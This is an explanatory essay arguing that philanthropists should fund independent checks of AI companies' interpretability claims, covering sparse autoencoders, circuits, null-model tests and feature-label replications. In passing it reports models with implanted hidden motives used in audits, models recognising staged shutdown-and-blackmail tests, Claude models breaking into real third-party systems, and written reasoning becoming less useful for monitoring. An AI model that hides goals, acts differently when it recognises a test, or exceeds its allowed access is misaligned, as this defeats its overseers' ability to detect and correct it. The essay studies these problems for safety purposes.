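# Independent verification of AI companies' interpretability claims as a role for philanthropy

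## What AI companies claim about the insides of their models, and the argument for paying outsiders to check

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. A language model, the kind of program behind Claude or ChatGPT, contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training on a large body of text sets their values. Engineers write the training procedure but not the procedure the finished model follows when it answers a question, and for the most part nobody knows what that second procedure is.

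AI companies now do much of the research into how their own models work. They publish claims that some part of a model represents a given concept, that a chain of steps explains a given behaviour, or that a new tool would expose a model's hidden aims. One proposal for philanthropists who care about AI safety is to pay people outside the companies to test these claims. Its supporters think this is the clearest thing charitable money can still add to a field that companies and investors now fund.

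### One sentence, traced through a model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how it does this. The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training text. Both methods would produce "Austin", so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

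The model splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers. Each layer transforms these lists with arithmetic, and the last layer gives a probability to every possible next token. The intermediate numbers are the *activations*. If the computation passes through "Texas" on its way to "Austin", the activations must contain some trace of that step.

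Finding where a model represents a concept is hard, because its individual units, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it cannot give each concept its own neuron. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions or units in the activations that they take to stand for one concept each. The best-known tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features out of many. Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool with 30 million features. To name a feature, a researcher reads the passages of text on which it is most active, judges what they have in common, and writes a label such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

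Next the researchers built a stand-in for Claude, with features in place of its neurons. The stand-in does not match Claude perfectly, so they made up the difference with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They used the stand-in to draw an *attribution graph*, a map of which features influence each other and the output on one prompt. They then pruned the map and grouped related features by hand. In the Dallas graph, the "Dallas" features feed the "Texas" features, which combine with the "capital" features to push the output towards "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct route to "Austin". A chain of features like these is a *circuit*, a subset of a model's parts that, according to the researchers, carries out a particular behaviour.

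The graph describes the stand-in, so the team also experimented on Claude itself, adding or removing directions in its activations to see how the output changed. This is called *steering*. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened too, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it produced words that were not capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a parallel sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

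Checking these claims requires the model's parameters, which Anthropic does not release for Claude. Anyone can download and inspect the parameters of an *open-weight model*. To check claims about a closed model, an outsider needs *white-box access*, which is permission to inspect the activations or parameters as well as the outputs. A sceptic who doubts that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a "Texas" feature can ask Anthropic for that access, or test the method on another model and argue about whether the result carries over.

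### Three kinds of claim

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review for the funder Schmidt Sciences, divides interpretability work into breaking a model into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. Companies' claims differ mainly in what there is to validate.

**A feature means X.** The claim that a unit stands for Texas is false if the unit is also active on a lot of text unrelated to Texas, or inactive on a lot of text about Texas. Some recent claims of this kind are modest and include a comparison with other methods. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied single neurons in open-weight models. They found that well-chosen neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually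 less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

Other claims are now written as full sentences. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a readable description. One copy of the model writes the description, a second copy tries to rebuild the original activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that nothing in this training explicitly rewards *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes, but they found that the descriptions grew more informative as training went on. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), includes a description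 that quotes a phrase about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the text the model was reading. Anyone can catch that mistake by checking the text, but a mistaken description of the model's reasoning is much harder to catch because there is no text to compare it with.

**A circuit explains behaviour Y.** Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers steered those features, the rhyme changed only when they did so at the line break. They concluded that the model plans its rhymes in advance.

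It is less clear how widely that conclusion applies. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their examples success cases and a biased sample. Their method of steering also guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, whatever the model really does, so they put most weight on changes in the final output. A circuit can also be right about every part it names but have low *completeness*, the degree to which it includes everything that contributes to the behaviour.

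**An interpretability tool would catch problem Z.** Researchers usually test this kind of claim in an *alignment audit*, an investigation of whether a model has hidden or unwanted goals or behaviours. Since nobody is certain which ordinary models have them, researchers build a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw, and see whether auditors can find it. Anthropic used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a concealed motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. AI auditors equipped with natural language autoencoders identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, without seeing the training data that had implanted it. Auditors without them succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. The autoencoders therefore raised the success rate at least fourfold, but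 auditors using them still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts. The test also covered only one artificial flaw, and Anthropic calls it a toy and interprets the result cautiously.

Most of these examples come from Anthropic, but the other large developers work on the same problems. Google DeepMind has an interpretability team, and OpenAI's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4 in 2024. Goodfire, the most prominent specialist startup, traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual training examples, according to Ai2, the non-profit research institute whose fully open training tools and data Goodfire used. Anthropic is among Goodfire's backers. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire repeatedly in the summer of 2026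 as they tried to understand how their own models had caused security breaches. The firms that make claims about interpretability are often the same ones that invest in it and buy it.

### From long-term understanding to near-term use

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team was the leading advocate of patiently taking the whole model apart, naming the pieces and working out how they fit together. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team's focus has moved substantially over the past year towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring models for misbehaviour that they do not put into words, and on forensic work to establish why a model misbehaved. It still does basic science, but with more attention to describing what models do at several levels of detail.

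Lindsey gives two reasons that bear directly on the value of checking. The first is that the simpler alternative to examining a model's insides, reading its outputs and the reasoning it writes before answering, may be getting less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The second is that models have caused real incidents, and people want to know why.

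Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is an example of the forensic work. In four cases Claude models broke into real third-party systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. What should be fixed depends heavily on whether the models were treating their targets as real, which is a question about their internal state. The episode also slightly supports outside scrutiny, although the evidence comes from a search through text, not from features or circuits. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of relevant ones. Its staff found these, including the fourth incident, while assembling material to share with METR, a non-profit evaluator.

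Google DeepMind's team made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that tries to solve particular safety problems directly. Neel Nanda presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His first case study was Anthropic's use of steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to investigate whether the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

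Mistakes matter more now that the purpose has changed. When the goal was full understanding some years off, a wrong label on a feature mostly wasted other researchers' time, and a later paper could correct it. A wrong reading now can affect a decision within weeks. Anthropic, for instance, tests its models in staged emergencies, including one in which a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and also learns something it could use to blackmail him. A model passes if it declines to blackmail him, unless it declined because it recognised the scene as staged. Natural language autoencoders produced descriptions of the model suspecting this even where its written reasoning showed no suspicion. Such descriptions appeared 16 per cent of the time in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, 26 per cent of the time on a standard set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent of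 the time in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

If those readings are right, good conduct in testing is weaker evidence about conduct in use than it appears. If they are too high, Anthropic is giving sound tests too little weight. The worst case is a reading that is too low, because a company would then trust tests that the model had recognised as tests. Anthropic has already used the method in the pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and in the audits of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations.

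Audits of this kind support formal statements about risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. One of the four supporting claims is that the company's alignment assessment makes such misalignment unlikely. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Interpretability is only one part of such assessments, and how much they depend on it is debatable.

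Anthropic says it protects against wrong readings by checking its readings against independent methods. One obvious comparison is the model's written reasoning, but Lindsey expects that evidence to deteriorate. When a monitor in deployment misses misbehaviour, the consequences may reveal the error, whereas a mislabelled feature in a research paper can go unnoticed for years. Whether it is acceptable to find out this way depends on how bad the missed behaviour is.

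### The philanthropic argument

Open Philanthropy, the American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, funded interpretability research before AI companies were spending heavily on it. Companies and venture investors now fund the field, so another grant for the same kind of research probably adds less than it once did.

Checking looks different, because a company has little reason to pay someone to refute its own claims. The case for paying outsiders has five premises, all of them necessary. The first three, if true, show that outside checking is worth doing. The last two are there because a reader could accept the first three and still think that the companies or a government should pay for the checking.

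1. **The claims matter for safety decisions.** Companies rely on interpretability findings when they release, monitor or retrain a model. If the findings only decorate decisions that the companies reach on other grounds, errors in them do little harm.
2. **Some of the claims are wrong or overstated.** Companies already publish many caveats of their own, as the examples above show. The premise therefore requires errors that the caveats do not cover, or caveats that drop out by the time a finding reaches a decision.
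3. **Outsiders can find this out.** They must be able to do so without the company's parameters, tools and computing budget, or else the company must be willing to share them.
4. **Nobody else will do it well enough without grants.** Academics, government institutes, rival companies and commercial assessors all have some reason to check. So do the developers: in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, the company announced that it was bringing in Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to evaluate its models and safeguards.
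5. **The money does more here than elsewhere.** The measure is *counterfactual impact*, the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. A grant for checking has to beat the other things the same funder could do for AI safety, including things that have nothing to do with interpretability.

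## What counts as independent verification

Suppose a company announces that one feature in its newest model detects French text. (This example is invented.) The company's researchers found that 960 of the 1,000 passages that most activated the feature were in French. When they suppressed the feature, the model began answering French questions in English.

An outsider who doubts a company's interpretability claim can rerun the original work, run a new test of the claim, look for conditions in which it fails, or critique the reasoning behind it. People often call all of these "replication", but they support different conclusions.

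### Four checks on one claim

In a *reproduction*, an outsider reruns the original code on the original data to check whether the numbers match. This definition follows the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). If the outsider also gets 960, the company reported its figure correctly, which rules out typing errors, lost files and invention, but the test may still be badly designed. If the company's text collection held only French and English, a feature for accented letters would score almost as well as a feature for French, and rerunning the code would not reveal the difference. If the outsider gets 700, the published record has a fault, perhaps an unmentioned filter or a different version of the model, but the feature may still detect French.

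A *replication* tests the same claim with a new implementation, new data or another model. In 2020, ACM, the professional society for computing, announced in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* that it was swapping its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated", so a "reproduced" result in an older computer science paper may be what other scientists call a replicated one.

*What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) sets a stricter test, under which a study replicates a claim only if success would raise confidence in the claim and failure would lower it. If the outsider gathers new text in ten languages and measures the same feature, the study qualifies, because either a good or a bad score would be informative. If the outsider cannot get into the company's model and looks for a French feature in an open-weight model instead, finding one would make the company's claim a little more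 plausible. Failing to find one would barely weaken the claim, because the company never said that other models had such a feature. Nosek and Errington would call this second study a test of generality.

If a proper replication fails, the original may have been wrong, the new attempt may have been faulty, or the claim may hold only under a condition nobody had noticed. Otto Loewi won a Nobel Prize for experiments on frogs which suggested that nerves signal by releasing a chemical, but he and others later failed to repeat the key result. As Nosek and Errington recount, Loewi had used winter frogs. The hearts of summer frogs are less sensitive to the chemical, which makes the effect much harder to see. The National Academies warn that finding out why a replication failed takes time and money.

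In a *stress test*, the outsider varies the conditions until the result stops holding. For the French feature, this might mean trying French typed without accents, Portuguese, French recipes with English ingredients, or an English essay that quotes Molière. If the feature passes, the label holds for the kinds of text the tester tried. If it is also active on Portuguese, the company should change the label to something like "Romance languages". That failure would be acceptable if the company only wanted to sort web pages, but not if it relied on the feature to route French users to a particular safety filter.

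A *critique* examines the argument without a new experiment. A critic could point out that the company looked only at passages on which the feature was most active, so the 960 figure doesn't show how often the feature was inactive on French passages. A sound critique shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, not that the claim is false. A critic who finds no flaw has shown that the reasoning is valid if the numbers are right.

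### False, or true with a missing detail

Zephaniah Roe, a student at the University of Chicago, complained on the forum LessWrong that he and his colleagues were struggling to replicate several well-received AI safety papers. He wrote that one popular paper was mostly false and looked good only because of a very specific evaluation method. He proposed paying a small team of early-career researchers about $200,000 a year to check the important papers, and several readers offered money.

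Roe declined to name the paper because a fair public explanation would take about ten hours, which he did not have. One commenter objected that a charge without examples was worthless. Roe's complaint is weak evidence about how many papers fail, but the discussion it started helps clarify what a failure means.

Another researcher replied that papers come in three kinds. Some are simply right. Others are basically right but fiddly, so a small bug or a detail missing from the paper can keep an experimenter from reproducing the result. The rest are misleading or false, including papers that omit the fact that their result holds only in a narrow setting. The researcher supported more replication but worried that people would confuse the fiddly papers with the misleading ones, since a failed replication alone doesn't show which kind a paper is.

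The unwritten details are *tacit knowledge*. Suppose the outsider's test of the French feature fails, and the company explains that the feature misfires on the first word of every passage, so testers have to ignore that word. The outsider makes the change and the feature works. The company will say that its claim still holds, and the outsider will say that the published claim was incomplete. Roe sided with the outsider in cases like this because a replication is supposed to show that people can get the result *without* inside knowledge. He added that a fiddly paper quickly becomes a misleading one if its claims are broad enough.

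His example came from computer security. *Fuzzing* finds bugs by feeding a program enormous numbers of semi-random inputs until it crashes. Many papers claimed improvements to the technique, but their results depended on random seeds and on how the researchers counted bugs. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 32 such papers and found problems with the experiments in all of them. They then spent more than 50,000 hours of processor time on their own tests, mostly comparing the popular fuzzer AFL with a newer version, AFLFast.

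In one pair of runs on the same program, the fuzzing tool AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs and another, AFLFast, found about 800. Over 30 runs of each, the median was 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast, so a researcher who ran each tool once could have concluded that the worse one was better. The results also depended on the starting file. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashes with an empty file but 24 with a small non-empty one, where AFL found 23. Counting distinct crashes was the worst problem. One common method treated 57,142 crashes in another program as distinct, but Klees and colleagues found that nine bug fixes dealt with all of them.

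Interpretability researchers make similar choices. Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, and researchers have to decide how active a feature must be before it counts as active. If a company trained five autoencoders and described only the one with the cleanest French feature, it would be leaving out the same sort of detail as the fuzzing papers did.

A good critique does not necessarily change what researchers do. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published since 2018 and found that many ignored the earlier advice. Some still repeated each experiment only three times. The reviewers also tried to reproduce claims from eight papers and could not fully support those claims. About three quarters of papers in the field came with code, which outsiders studying a closed AI model cannot count on.

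### Why a check needs a null model

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time reported that some brain regions had responded. Everyone knew in advance that a dead salmon could not respond, so the result had to be an error. The software had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number, and some came out positive by chance.

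A verifier can also test an interpretability claim against a *null model*, a version of the system that cannot contain what the researcher claims to have found. For a language model, the obvious choice is a network with the same architecture and random parameters, because it has learned nothing. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, produce plausible explanations for these networks too.

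This could easily happen with the French feature. French words enter any network as different numbers from English words, and random arithmetic does not completely scramble the difference. With enough features to choose from, somebody will find one that is active mostly on French. To learn whether 960 out of 1,000 is impressive, the company should randomise the model's parameters, run the whole procedure again, including the search for the best feature, and record the score. It should do this several times. With *B* random networks, the probability of doing this well by luck is estimated as

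p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1).

If none of 20 random networks reaches 960, p is 1/21, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. If three reach it, p is 4/21, or about 0.19, which is weak evidence for the company's claim.

*Dead Salmons* ran this test on BERT, an older language model from Google. The paper trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a property off the activations, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing. The paper then trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random parameters. No layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend.

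The experiment gives reason to doubt that an accurate probe shows what a model has learned to compute, but it does not show that BERT knows nothing about sentiment. Other findings hold up under the same kind of test. In a second model, the team looked for the latitude and longitude of places in the activations for their names. They compared the trained model with a version that kept its trained word representations but had randomised layers above them. The word representations alone already carried much of the geography, but the last layers of the trained model clearly outperformed the random ones. The choice of null determines what a comparison tests, and this one tested what the later layers add.

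More broadly, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error and stated alternatives that the evidence has to rule out. Such an estimate can go wrong in four ways. A different random start or sample of text might pick out a different feature. Perhaps no single feature tracks French well, and the company has found only the best of several poor matches. The feature may carry information about French that the model never uses, in which case "detects" is too strong a word. Or several incompatible explanations may fit the evidence equally well.

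Some researchers would rather improve the methods than add statistics. *Dead Salmons* argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are statistics, introduced one case at a time. Others prefer to judge an explanation by whether it is useful, but that test also needs a null, because a random network might have been just as useful. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. That seems right, but companies then need to say which of their findings are exploratory.

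Some null tests need at most one extra run of the model, so the compute required is a poor reason to skip them. Outsiders without access to a model's parameters have a better reason to skip tests that randomise them, but they can still ask whether the company ran those tests and what it found.

### When several explanations fit

The fourth problem, *non-identifiability*, is the hardest because more data of the same kind doesn't solve it. Suppose a model can recognise French by two routes, one that detects accents and one that detects common words such as "est" and "les", and either is enough on its own. One team switches off everything except the accent route, sees that the model still recognises French, and publishes the accent circuit. A second team does the same with the word route. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour perfectly and are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't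 help.

An extra experiment can distinguish the rival explanations. If researchers force the accent route on while the model reads English, the model reports French, but the word circuit wrongly predicts no change. Forcing the word route on exposes the same flaw in the accent circuit, so only an explanation with both routes fits the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* contains a proof for a toy system with this structure. In a large model, nobody knows beforehand which experiments will distinguish the rival explanations. Until someone finds them, an honest report should include every explanation that fits.

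The set of explanations that fit a single network can be very large. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits did the task perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could be read as logical steps such as AND and OR in an average of about 536 ways. That makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

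This may not carry over to language models, which are vastly larger and do many things at once. The evidence from Méloux and colleagues is mixed. The number of explanations rose steeply with the size of the network, but it fell when the network had to learn several functions together, at least up to four. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers alone. They accept that results from toy networks may be misleading, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

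They also ask whether uniqueness matters. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. If a company only wants its French circuit to predict the model's behavior on text like the text it tested, either explanation will do. Uniqueness matters more when the company wants to rely on the explanation for different text, because explanations that agree on the tested text can disagree elsewhere. On French typed without accents, for example, the accent circuit predicts that the model will fail, but the model works as before.

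More than one circuit may explain the same model behavior, so a replicating team cannot refute a published circuit just by finding a different one, or show that it is the only one just by finding it again.

### Independent of what?

A check is independent to the extent that nobody who gains from a particular result can change that result or stop its publication. This depends on who employs the checker, who funds the work, who controls access to the model, who decides what the checker may publish, and whether the checker has a stake in the method. A checker can be independent in some of these respects but not others. For example, an academic might work for a university but take a grant from a donor with shares in an AI company.

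A researcher at a rival company has no reason to protect the reputation of the company being checked and may want to damage it, but rivals who use the same method share an interest in the method's reputation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for example, replicated Anthropic's early work on sparse autoencoders and was enthusiastic about the technique. He also noticed that the autoencoder used nearly identical directions to detect features that were almost never active. Anthropic's researchers took up this observation in an informal note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the company publishes its interpretability work.

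Teams with different employers can still make the same mistake. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* is a post by a member of another team that had arrived at much the same technique as Anthropic, with both following an earlier post by other researchers. The post treats this overlap as a form of replication. The overlap is some evidence that the method does what both teams thought, but if neither team had compared its features with those of a random network, both could have been wrong in the same way.

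Shone and Dunlap are a weaker case on paper, because they studied single neurons as Anthropic fellows and so were not independent of the company by employer or funder. But they used open-weight models, which outsiders can test without asking permission, and their verdict on the approach was mixed. An insider's finding deserves more trust when it is unwelcome to the company, though outsiders don't see the unwelcome findings that go unpublished.

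A verifier can share a draft with the company before publication and remain independent, as long as the company can comment but cannot veto or delay publication, and the verifier reports what changed. Sharing a draft is the easiest way to discover a missing detail. When asked, Roe admitted that he had not emailed the researchers whose paper he could not replicate, and that he had no good reason for skipping this step. The dictionary-learning comparison was published without giving Anthropic a chance to respond, and its author warned readers that he might have misrepresented the company's work as a result. A verifier is not independent if its contract makes access to the model conditional on the company's approval of the text.

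Critics without access to a company's models have the most freedom. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), working at a school of philosophy in Munich and at Caltech, examined Anthropic's feature claims in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. French public money partly funded both the dead salmons paper and the XOR paper. No AI company could have stopped any of these papers. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, some people in the field feel that work without access to models is less relevant. That is mostly mistaken for critique, since anyone can see from a published paper that it lacks a null model, but it has more force for the other three checks. A critic who suspects that the French feature is also active on Portuguese cannot check without access to the model.

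Only the company can give an outside checker access to its models, so access tends to reduce the checker's independence somewhat, even when the terms are generous. A checker who is completely free to publish this year still needs the company's goodwill to get access to next year's model.

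## Do features mean what their labels say

Claims about features are the easiest interpretability claims for outsiders to test. Anyone can download an open-weight model and a ready-made set of its features, then check whether the feature labelled "coffee" is related to coffee. The results depend heavily on how the tester interprets the label.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, represents each token at each layer as a list of 4,096 numbers. Call this list x. A sparse autoencoder approximates it as

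x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here b is a list of 4,096 numbers that is the same for every token. Each d_i is the direction of one feature, also a list of 4,096 numbers, and is fixed after training. The number f_i(x) is how active feature i is on this token. It is zero for nearly all features, and feature i *fires* when f_i(x) is above zero. Llama Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for this model, has versions with 32,768 and 131,072 features per layer, many more than the 4,096 numbers in x.

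If x̂ is the approximation, training tries to make this quantity small, averaged over millions of tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its size. With λ at zero, the autoencoder can use thousands of features on every token and reconstruct x very well, but no person could read the result. With a very large λ it uses almost no features and reconstructs x badly. Some newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the few dozen strongest features on each token.

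The formula has no term for concepts. Researchers hope that sparse features will match concepts, since any one passage is about only a few things. But a sparse and accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that they will, as Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

The sparsity penalty can make a feature's label misleading. Suppose a token is about Dallas, and the autoencoder describes it with a "Dallas" feature and a "Texas" feature, each with an activation of 1. The penalty is 2λ. If the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles, a single direction halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, and the penalty drops to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "Dallas" feature that already includes Texas, and a "Texas" feature that fires on the rest of the state but not on Dallas. Researchers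 call this *feature absorption*. Someone who reads only the passages on which the "Texas" feature fires won't see that it misses Dallas.

### Precision, recall and causal effect

A researcher who labels a feature "Texas" might mean that when the feature fires, the text is about Texas. The share of firings for which this is true is the feature's *precision*. The researcher might also mean that when the text is about Texas, the feature fires. The share of Texas tokens for which this is true is the feature's *recall*. Or the researcher might be making a claim about *causal effect*, that steering the feature changes the model's behaviour in a way related to Texas.

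Suppose a feature labelled "Texas" fires on 1,000 tokens in a large body of text, 900 of them about Texas. Its precision is 900/1,000, or 90 per cent. If the text contains 9,000 tokens about Texas, its recall is 900/9,000, or 10 per cent. The label looks excellent to anyone who checks only the tokens the feature fires on, but the feature misses 8,100 tokens about Texas.

Whether precision or recall matters more depends on how the feature is used. A researcher who concludes that the model is representing Texas because a feature fired is relying on precision. If an auditor concludes that the model was not deceiving anyone because a "deception" feature did not fire, that inference relies on recall, and with a recall of 10 per cent it has very little support. The second kind of inference is often more important for safety work.

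The usual way of labelling features is better at measuring precision than recall. Autoencoders have far too many features for people to read, so a language model looks at passages where a feature fires and writes a label. A language model then uses the label to predict where the feature will fire in other passages, and the label's score is how well those predictions match the actual firings. Because the label is based on passages where the feature fires, this method reveals little about passages where the label applies but the feature doesn't fire.

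A feature's causal effect is separate from its precision and recall. Steering with feature i means replacing x with x + αd_i, where α sets the strength. A feature could have perfect precision and recall but no causal effect, if the model never uses the information. It could also have a strong and reliable effect that the label describes wrongly.

### What Anthropic claimed in 2023 and 2024

Anthropic researchers published *Towards Monosemanticity* on the Transformer Circuits Thread in October 2023. They argued that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding" because many neurons respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated things. They reported that sparse autoencoders found interpretable features in a small one-layer model, and that these features were effectively invisible in the neurons and could be used to steer the model's output.

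The company repeated both claims for a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Its largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. The best-known one stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures. In one steering experiment, the researchers set a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum and asked Claude for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. Claude had previously suggested walking, but now it recommended walking across a bridge.

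Anthropic's 2023 paper acknowledged that the features were probably not "completely monosemantic", meaning that some stood for more than one thing, and that not all of them were cleanly interpretable. In later work on steering, also from 2024, its researchers wrote that people should treat automatic labels as hypotheses. Ronge and colleagues, who set out to test both claims, object that presentations like Anthropic's show the most successful features and leave the proportion of bad ones unclear.

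### Coffee, coffins and climate change

Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet, so they used Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller version of Llama Scope, with one autoencoder for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the labels.

Anthropic's basic results held up. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on "coffee" and "espresso", and on German and Japanese translations of the same passage. Its activation rose with how closely a sentence related to coffee, as rated on a four-step scale from Anthropic's paper. When the researchers turned it up, Llama completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they turned it down, Llama stopped giving "coffee" as the ending to a sentence about a Brazilian crop that Swedes have for breakfast. Even this feature did not fire on some coffee terms, such as "ristretto", "portafilter"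 and "crema".

Other labels were much worse. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers turned it down and gave Llama the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, Llama used "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature had a predictable causal effect, but on a string of letters. A feature for "Morocco" likewise fired on "morsel" and "morals". A feature for exposure to hazards or influential experiences fired just as readily on the exposure of a photograph.

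The feature "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on the word "coffee" alone, but it fired on "cup of poison". Another feature, which o4-mini had connected with climate change, fired on more than 96 per cent of all tokens, so it can't be a precise indicator of that topic. If one token in a thousand concerned climate change, its precision could be at most about 0.1 per cent. Most of these firings may be weak, but counting only the strong ones means adding a threshold to the label, and a stricter threshold usually lowers recall.

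Five features in layer 18 had labels about coffee. To test whether the labels distinguished them, Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to fit each label, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for the one about café culture, and measured how all five features responded to all five lists. The intended feature had the strongest response on only two of the lists. Someone who wanted to suppress talk of cafés but not of coffee would have had to find the right feature by trial and error.

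The effect of steering also depended on its strength. With a tennis feature at strength 1, Llama's answer for its favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at strength 2. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5, hot tea at 6, and broken grammar at 8. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" made Llama give the American robin as its example of a bird at every strength the researchers tried.

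The researchers say they hand-picked these cases. They did not sample features at random, so their results can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Each steering result comes from a short output with one fixed random seed. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a further problem with comparing features, which is that the directions d_i in Llama Scope differ in length. Among 40 features in the larger version, the lengths ranged from 0.87 to 2.14, so the same steering strength can push more than twice as hard on one feature as on another. That could explain why different features need different strengths, though not why one feature goes from coffee to tea to nonsense.

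Ronge and colleagues argue that a few easily found failures are enough to worry about if people want to use the method where safety is at stake. They are right about users who pick a feature by its label. The failures do less damage to what Anthropic literally claimed, that interpretable features exist and that some can steer a model, which the replication confirmed. But that claim doesn't justify trusting a label that nobody has examined.

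They also recommend spending less effort on which texts make a feature fire and more on what the feature does to the output. In a footnote to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's researchers had already reported that a feature's activation predicts the effect of switching it off much less accurately than an estimate that accounts for the feature's influence on the output. The standard labels are still based on activation.

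### When a machine grades the labels

Two outside studies give reasons to be careful about relying on a good average score when there are millions of labels, too many for people to read.

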